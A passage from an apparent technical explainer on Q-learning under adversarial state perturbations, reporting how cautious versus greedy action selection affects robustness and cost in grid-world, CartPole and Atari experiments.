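where $\tilde s$ is the possibly altered observation. The same worst-case calculation also sets the targets in training. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, from November 2026, separates the two uses. It trains a variant that gathers experience with the cautious rule but learns from ordinary targets and plays greedily, and then tests each learned set of Q-values with both rules.

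Most of the protection came from using the cautious rule during play. On a five-by-five grid with 500 random seeds, the new variant, playing greedily, did about as well under attack as ordinary Q-learning. With the Q-values from Sun and Zheng's training, cautious play improved the worst result over greedy play on 89.6 per cent of the seeds. In CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, ordinary networks with no robust training scored about 300 out of 500 when playing greedily under a random search for damaging perturbations. The same networks scored 500 with the cautious rule.

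The CartPole networks evidently had good enough Q-values at the true states, and failed because greedy play relies on a single observation, which had been altered. But CartPole's input is four physical quantities, including the pole's angle, so there is no image that could contain a faint pattern. The result shows that a Q-network can be fragile without brittle visual features, but doesn't show whether Atari networks have them.

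The cautious rule can also lower reward when there is no attacker and slow down decisions. On the small grid, average reward without an attacker fell from about 7 to −687, because the player often kept avoiding a possible bomb until time ran out. Sun and Zheng's Atari version lost much less, scoring 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway without an attack, compared with 21 and 34 for ordinary play. In CartPole, checking two values for each of the four inputs meant considering 16 possible states, which made each decision about 34 times slower. The same check on an Atari frame would involve 2 to the power of 28,224 combinations, so a version for pixels has to learn which true frames are plausible.
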